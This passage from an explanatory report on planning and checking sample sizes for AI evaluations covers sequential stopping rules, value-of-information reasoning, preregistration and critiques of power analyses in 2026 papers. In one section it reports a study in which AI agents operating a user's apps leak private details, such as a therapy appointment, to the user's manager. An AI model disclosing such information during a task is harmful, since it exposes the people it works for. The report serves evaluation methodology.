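The formula for K assumes that the evaluator wants an average score and that errors cancel across items, but these assumptions don't always hold. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulates comparisons of two models against human ratings of subjective qualities such as toxicity. With the total number of responses fixed, collecting as many as 100 per item could make the comparison more reliable than spreading them over more items. One of the paper's measures is the absolute gap between a model's rating and the average human rating. Noise in either rating tends to widen that gap on every item, so the error doesn't cancel when items are added.

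If an AI model grades the answers, its preferences can create another error that extra items do not reduce. A judge that favours one system's style will keep favouring it as items are added. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls adding items futile against this part of the error, which only more judges can reduce.

### Spending in stages

An evaluator can save money by running items in batches and stopping if an early batch answers the question, but the stopping rule affects how to interpret the result. The batches must also be random subsets, because if the easy items come first, stopping early will overstate the model's performance.

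Stopping when the interval reaches a target width is usually safe, because the width depends on how much the results vary, not on which conclusion they support. Beribisky and colleagues mention such sequential procedures as a development in precision planning. Success rates near 0% or 100% are an exception, because the score then determines the width. Suppose the rule is to run at least 20 items and stop when the half-width is 5 points or less. If the model solves the first 20, the normal formula gives a zero-width interval and the study stops immediately. With a Wilson interval, a perfect run would continue to 35 items. Setting the minimum number of items from the largest plausible variance is safer still.

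Stopping when a test becomes significant is much more dangerous. Suppose two models are equally capable, and an evaluator tests the difference after each of five equal batches, planning to stop at the first p-value below 5%. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%. It would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) if the five tests used separate data, but each test includes all the earlier data, so their results tend to agree. The chance keeps rising with more tests, and an evaluator who could continue indefinitely would eventually find a significant difference between any two equally capable models.

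*Group-sequential methods* prevent this by setting a stricter significance level at each look. Pocock's method uses the same level at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming method requires very strong evidence at early looks and keeps the level of the final test close to 5%. The table applies both methods to the comparison of two models that disagree on 20% of items, which needed 1,736 items to detect a 3-point difference with 80% power.

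| | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level at look 1 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| Level at look 2 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| Level at look 3 | 5% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| Level at look 4 | 5% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Level at look 5 | 5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Overall false-positive rate | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| Most items needed for 80% power | – | about 2,130 | about 1,790 |

O'Brien–Fleming adds only 3% to the largest possible sample. If the true difference is 3 points, about six studies in ten stop by the fourth look, at roughly 1,430 items. Pocock makes very early stops easier but requires 23% more items when the study runs to the end. An evaluator who can't fix the number or timing of the looks can use an *alpha-spending function*, which sets in advance how much of the 5% may be used by the time any given fraction of the items is complete. A *confidence sequence* gives intervals that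 remain valid whenever the evaluator stops, but it requires more items, 2.15 times as many by Kotawala's figure.

These methods control false positives but don't remove the exaggeration in results from studies that stop early. Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule, a study can stop at the second look only if the observed difference is at least 5.4 points, even if the true difference is 3. A developer who will act on the size of the improvement should set a minimum number of items, large enough for a precise estimate, before allowing an early stop.

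Stopping early needs no correction if the remaining items can't change whether the model is cleared. In the 83-item test against a 20% threshold, the evaluator clears the model if it solves 10 items or fewer. Once the model solves an eleventh, no later result can clear it, so stopping there leaves the error rates unchanged. A model with a true solve rate of 30% would reach its eleventh success after about 37 items on average, less than half the full set. By stopping, the evaluator gives up the chance to find the model significantly above the threshold, which matters only if the developer would respond differently to "above" and "undetermined".

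### When more data would not change the decision

A study is worth paying for if its result might change a decision. *Value-of-information* methods estimate how much the data are worth by comparing the expected cost of the decision with and without them. *Sample Size Justification* warns that this calculation is notoriously difficult, mainly because it requires assigning a monetary value to the consequences. Rough values can still show whether a planned sample is far too small or larger than needed.

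Suppose a model is either dangerous and completes 20% of a class of hacking tasks, or safe and completes 10%. The developer puts the chance that it is dangerous at 30%. Unnecessary safeguards would cost $1 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would cost $100 million. Without an evaluation, the developer should impose the safeguards, since the expected waste is only 70% of $1 million, or $700,000. No evaluation could save more than that, so the developer should not pay more than that for one.

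The 83-item test has no value here because the developer should impose the safeguards whatever the result. Even if the model passes, there is still a 2.2% chance that it is dangerous, and 2.2% of $100 million is more than the safeguards cost. With a stricter cut-off, the same 83 items become useful.

| Items | Clear the model if it solves | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 10 or fewer | $0 |
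| 83 | 7 or fewer | about $180,000 |
| 166 | 19 or fewer | about $470,000 |
| 332 | 43 or fewer | about $660,000 |
| Unlimited | – | $700,000 |

Bacchetti argues that each extra observation is worth less than the one before, so halving a sample always keeps more than half its value. In this example, that pattern holds from 166 items upwards but not below, where halving the sample from 166 to 83 keeps less than 40% of the saving. When one mistake is far worse than the other, a small sample can rarely overturn the cautious choice, so its value may be close to zero. Bacchetti is right that 80% power marks no natural boundary, but a study can still be too small to be worth running.

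Before any evaluation, a developer can check whether the most favourable result the sample could produce would change the decision. If the developer presumes a model dangerous until it scores significantly below 20%, ten attempts are too few. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20% would fail all ten 11% of the time, so even a score of zero would not be significant at the 5% level. The developer needs at least fourteen independent attempts. If it can afford only ten, and their sole purpose is to clear the model, it should not run the evaluation.

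More data can also be useless because the question is already settled. Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones three times, so an eleventh attempt could add nothing to the finding that it can complete the attack. AISI was less certain about real networks, because its simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It therefore planned tests on hardened and monitored networks, where even a few attempts could change its assessment.

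## Writing the justification and checking someone else's

The best time to write a sample-size justification is before anyone runs the model, because readers then know that the evaluator didn't choose the target to suit the result. Researchers call this *preregistration*, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes it as best practice for AI evaluations. The Network wants evaluators to approve the experiments and a draft of the results report before they start setting up the model. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol in which evaluators set goals, design the evaluation, plan the project and then register the plan. They can revise it later if they document and justify the changes.

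### What to put in the plan

| What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The claim: an estimate, a threshold verdict or a comparison | The evaluator can wait for the results and make whichever claim they support. |
| The population of items | Readers can't tell whether the interval covers only these items or all similar ones. |
| The target width or effect, and the reason for it | The evaluator can work the target out from the sample. |
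| The error rates | The stricter limit may apply to the less serious mistake. |
| The assumed variance and its source | If the interval is too wide, readers can't tell which assumption was wrong. |
| Groups of related items, and their intra-class correlation | Fifty variants of one task may count as fifty tasks. |
| Attempts per item, and how the evaluator combines them | A best-of-five score can pass for an average. |
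| The stopping rule | The evaluator can stop when the score looks good. |

The plan should also give the number of items that will produce the final score, which may be much smaller than the benchmark. Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to improve a model's performance, and the International Network advises doing this on separate items. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. A 200-item benchmark would then provide only 40 to 60 items for the score, and the half-width at a 50% success rate would be 13 to 15 points instead of 7. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more, so an evaluator with 200 items should probably tune on far fewer than 140.

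### Four model paragraphs

Nassar, Levis and colleagues (2022) give a good example of planning for an estimate in *Sample size and precision of estimates in studies of depression screening tool accuracy*. They wanted to estimate the percentage of studies that reported a sound sample-size calculation and the percentage that reported plausible confidence intervals. They took likely values from an earlier review, allowed for the possibility that both had doubled, and calculated that 150 studies would keep the full width of the first interval below 10 percentage points and the second below 15. They aimed for up to 160, because extra studies would require only more labour. They found 106, and the first interval was 12 points wide, which readers can tell was a miss because the paper stated its target.

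The paragraphs below do the same for AI evaluations. The policies, pilots and experts are invented. An evaluator who wants an estimate might write:

> We will estimate how often the model finds a known vulnerability in open-source software in one attempt. Maintainers told us they would prepare differently for a model that finds 40% than for one that finds 50%, so we want a 95% interval less than 10 points wide. We will draw 154 projects at random from a public registry and four vulnerabilities at random from each, 616 in all. We calculated this sample size using the largest possible variance, 0.25, and an intra-class correlation of 0.2, which we estimated from a pilot on other projects. If the correlation is 0.3, the half-width will be 5.4 points instead of 5. We will run every item once and cluster the standard errors by project.

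For a threshold verdict:

> Our policy requires stronger safeguards for a model that can complete at least 20% of network-intrusion tasks. We presume that this model can, and will release it without those safeguards only if it completes 10 or fewer of 82 tasks, with one attempt at each. Every task uses a different network, drawn at random from the kinds our policy covers. By the exact binomial test, a model with a 20% success rate has a 4.6% chance of passing, and our policy allows up to 5%. A model with a 10% success rate has an 81% chance of passing. We accept that many models between 10% and 20% will get safeguards that our policy doesn't require for them. We will stop if the model completes an eleventh task, because it can then no longer pass.

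For a comparison:

> We will repeat our full safety testing if the new model is significantly better than its predecessor at these coding tasks. An improvement of 3 points would be enough to make our earlier risk assessment unreliable. Each model will attempt the same 1,736 tasks once. We will draw the tasks at random from our pool, with no two from the same codebase. If the models' results differ on 20% of the tasks, a two-sided McNemar's test at the 5% level has 80% power to detect a 3-point difference. In a pilot on 200 other tasks, the results differed on 33 (16.5%), so assuming 20% leaves a margin. If they differ on 25%, power falls to 71%. We will test once, after the last task. If the difference is not significant, we will reuse the earlier assessment only if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for the improvement is below 3 points. Equally capable models whose results differ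 on 20% of the tasks have an 87% chance of meeting that condition.

And for a study with limited resources:

> Our experts can grade 40 transcripts before the release date, so the model will attempt 40 tasks once each. For a score near 50%, the 95% interval will extend about 15 points in each direction. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce this to 11 points. The planned sample is enough to tell a model that usually succeeds from one that usually fails, and we will use the result to decide whether to pay for a larger study. The sample is too small to compare this model with its predecessor. Even if the two had different outcomes on only 20% of tasks, we would have 80% power only for differences of 18 points or more.

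### Checking a justification

A reviewer can check many justifications with two approximations. For a single success rate near 50%, the half-width in percentage points is about 98/√n, and the minimum detectable effect with 80% power is about 140/√n. If two models attempt separate sets of n items, both figures are about 1.4 times as large.

When an effect has been chosen to fit the sample, the practice Bland complained about, the sample size is often a round number and the effect is not. An evaluator who starts from a 5-point effect gets 785 items, while one who starts from 500 items gets an effect of 6.3 points. This pattern isn't proof, but if the stated target equals 140/√n and nobody has explained why an effect of that size matters, the reviewer should ask what the developer would do about an effect half as large.

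A reader can use the same arithmetic to spot a half-width reported as the detectable difference, because the reported figure will equal 98/√n instead of 140/√n. With 385 items, the reported detectable difference would be 5 points, when the evaluation can reliably detect only differences of 7 points or more.

If an evaluator counts repeated attempts at the same item as independent items, the interval will be too narrow for the number of items. For example, a half-width of 3.1 points for a score near 50% implies a sample size of about 1,000. If the benchmark has only 200 items, the evaluator probably counted five attempts at each one.

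Related items are harder to spot, because the reviewer has to find out how the items were made. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested whether AI agents that operate a user's apps disclose private information, for example by including a therapy appointment in a status update for the user's manager. They had a language model generate 117 scenarios by varying 28 handwritten ones, and their power analysis counts all 117. If differences between the original 28 accounted for 20% of the variance, the 117 scenarios would provide only as much information as about 72 independent ones.

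Words such as "comparable" or "equivalent" without a stated margin are a sign that someone has read a non-significant result as "no difference", because any equivalence test needs a margin. The reviewer should then look at the end of the interval furthest from zero. Georgantas (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, handles a non-significant result well. The study compared how well an elaborate AI system for scoring research papers and a one-paragraph prompt to the same model separated accepted papers from rejected ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The system did better by 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.16 (p = 0.09). Georgantas calculated that a sample of 100 papers could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.10 or more, and therefore claimed neither superiority nor equivalence. The interval implies a slightly larger figure, about 0.12, which supports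 the same conclusion. The abstract is less carefully worded, because it describes the short prompt as doing the task "almost as well" when an advantage of 0.16 for the full system is still plausible.

Rao and Jaggi (2026), in *BUDGETBENCH*, are similarly cautious about whether limiting the text a model receives worsens its answers. Their first pilot, with 89 items per task, found almost no difference, but they call the question "unresolved" because no paired interval establishes equivalence. If the two conditions disagreed on 20% of items, a test on 89 items could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more.

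### Power calculated from the observed effect

Some researchers calculate power after a study by treating the observed effect as the true one. The result depends only on the p-value, so it adds no new information. In a simple two-sided test, a p-value of 0.01 converts to about 73% power, and 0.001 to about 91%. A reviewer can recognise this practice by a power figure in the results next to the observed rates.

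Goel and Gurevych, for example, report in their appendix "retrospective power" of at least 0.997 for each of four comparisons. Two of these compare the leak rate when agents read a text description of apps with the rate when they had to work through the live apps. The reported rate rose from 14% to 43% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 46% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The power figures for these two comparisons, 0.997 and 0.999, match a sample of 50, the number of scenarios each agent attempted in the live apps. But most attempts ran out of steps before finishing, so the 43% is 6 out of 14 runs and the 80% is 8 out of 10. The comparison for Sonnet also mixes two measures, because the 46% includes runs in which the agent refused to act, while the 80% covers only runs in which it engaged with the task. Without refusals, the earlier rate was 54.5%, or 54 out of 99.

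If all the runs are independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.015 for Opus and 0.18 for Sonnet. The Sonnet comparison is therefore not significant, despite its reported power of 99.9%. Goel and Gurevych warn readers about the 14 and 10 runs, but a reader who relied on the power figures would have no reason to worry about them.

A second table in the same appendix is much more useful. Goel and Gurevych list the minimum detectable effect at 80% and 95% power for the main study, the live apps and each of three types of leak. For the type with only 18 scenarios, the minimum detectable effect is 26 points at 80% power. They sensibly treat differences between the types as descriptive and don't test them.

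These figures still need a correction. The main study's detectable difference is 11.7 points, starting from a leak rate of 65%. Goel and Gurevych describe this as the figure for a test comparing two groups, but they used the formula for comparing one group with a fixed value. With two separate groups of 117, a test could reliably detect only a rise of about 16 points or more. Since all the agents faced the same scenarios, a paired calculation would be better than either formula. It gives 11.7 points if two agents disagree on about 22% of scenarios, so the published figure may be roughly right for some pairs of agents.

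For the live apps, the smallest effect detectable with the runs that counted would also have been more informative than retrospective power. With 14 such runs, the study could reliably detect a rise in Opus's leak rate from 14% only if the new rate was about 49% or higher.

### What official guidance asks for

The International Network's best-practice document, published in July 2026, gives the most specific advice. It recommends using power analysis to choose the number of items, running several trials per item, balancing the number of trials against the budget and documenting that choice. It also recommends reporting standard errors or intervals with the results, but it doesn't ask evaluators to set a target width beforehand. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice for evaluators with little money.

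The US guidance, NIST AI 800-2, appears to have still been a draft in early October 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the first public version came out on 30 January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. The draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but NIST's announcement includes no target for power or interval width.

The NIST centre responsible for the draft is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions, and FedScoop reports that the best models score about 67%, without giving an interval. Readers can calculate that its half-width is about 4 points if the questions are independent.

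The EU has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, and its chapter on safety and security covers evaluations in Appendix 3. According to the International Network, evaluations must be shown to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. None of these requirements sets a target for interval width, but an evaluator would find it hard to demonstrate reproducibility with an interval so wide that a repeat of the study could give almost any score.

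The explicit advice on choosing the number of items is therefore about statistical power, so an evaluator who wants to estimate a capability has to choose a target interval width without official guidance.

### How often researchers justify their samples

Medical reporting guidelines ask for sample-size calculations, but many researchers leave them out or report them incompletely. Charles and colleagues (2009) surveyed randomised trials from 2005 and 2006. *Sample size estimation practices in research protocols submitted to Danish scientific ethics committees* cites their finding that 5% of the trials reported no calculation and 43% gave too little information to repeat the calculation. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials* cites their finding that 19% did not adequately report their assumptions about the control group. The corresponding assumption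 in an AI evaluation is the expected success rate, and without it nobody can check the variance.

Other reviews found similar gaps. The Danish paper cites a 2013 study of UK trials in which only 42% of protocols contained everything needed to repeat the sample size calculation. The control-group paper found detailed inputs for 48 of 76 calculations in trials of childhood cancer treatments, some from the 1970s. *Inadequate reporting of sample size calculations in cluster randomised trials* (Rutterford, Taljaard and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 166 trials that assigned whole groups of people to a treatment, and also found the reporting inadequate.

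Few researchers who need precise estimates plan for them. Nassar and colleagues examined 106 studies, published between 2018 and 2021, of how accurately questionnaires detect depression. Only 27 (25%) mentioned a sample-size calculation, and only 12 (11%) described a plausible one based on precision. That was up from 3% in the earlier review, but the intervals were not noticeably narrower. Sensitivity is the share of people with depression whom the questionnaire identifies. Its interval was at most 10 percentage points wide in only 7% of studies, and at least 21 points wide in 56%.

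The main reason is that most participants don't count towards sensitivity. The median study had 243 participants, but only 37 with depression. At a sensitivity of 80%, 37 people give a half-width of about 13 points. An AI evaluation can have the same problem if its sample size refers to all the runs but only some count, as with the 14 out of 50 for Claude Opus 4.7.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for AI evaluations. The closest figure in Carro and colleagues is about reproducibility. It comes from a 2024 review in which 17 of 24 AI benchmarks lacked easy-to-run scripts for replicating the original results. Card, Henderson and colleagues came closer when they predicted that 46% of published language-model comparisons had adequate power, but they did not count how many papers had justified their sample sizes. Anyone who makes such a count should also check the calculations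 themselves, because 15 of the 27 calculations that Nassar and colleagues found did not describe a plausible precision-based method.
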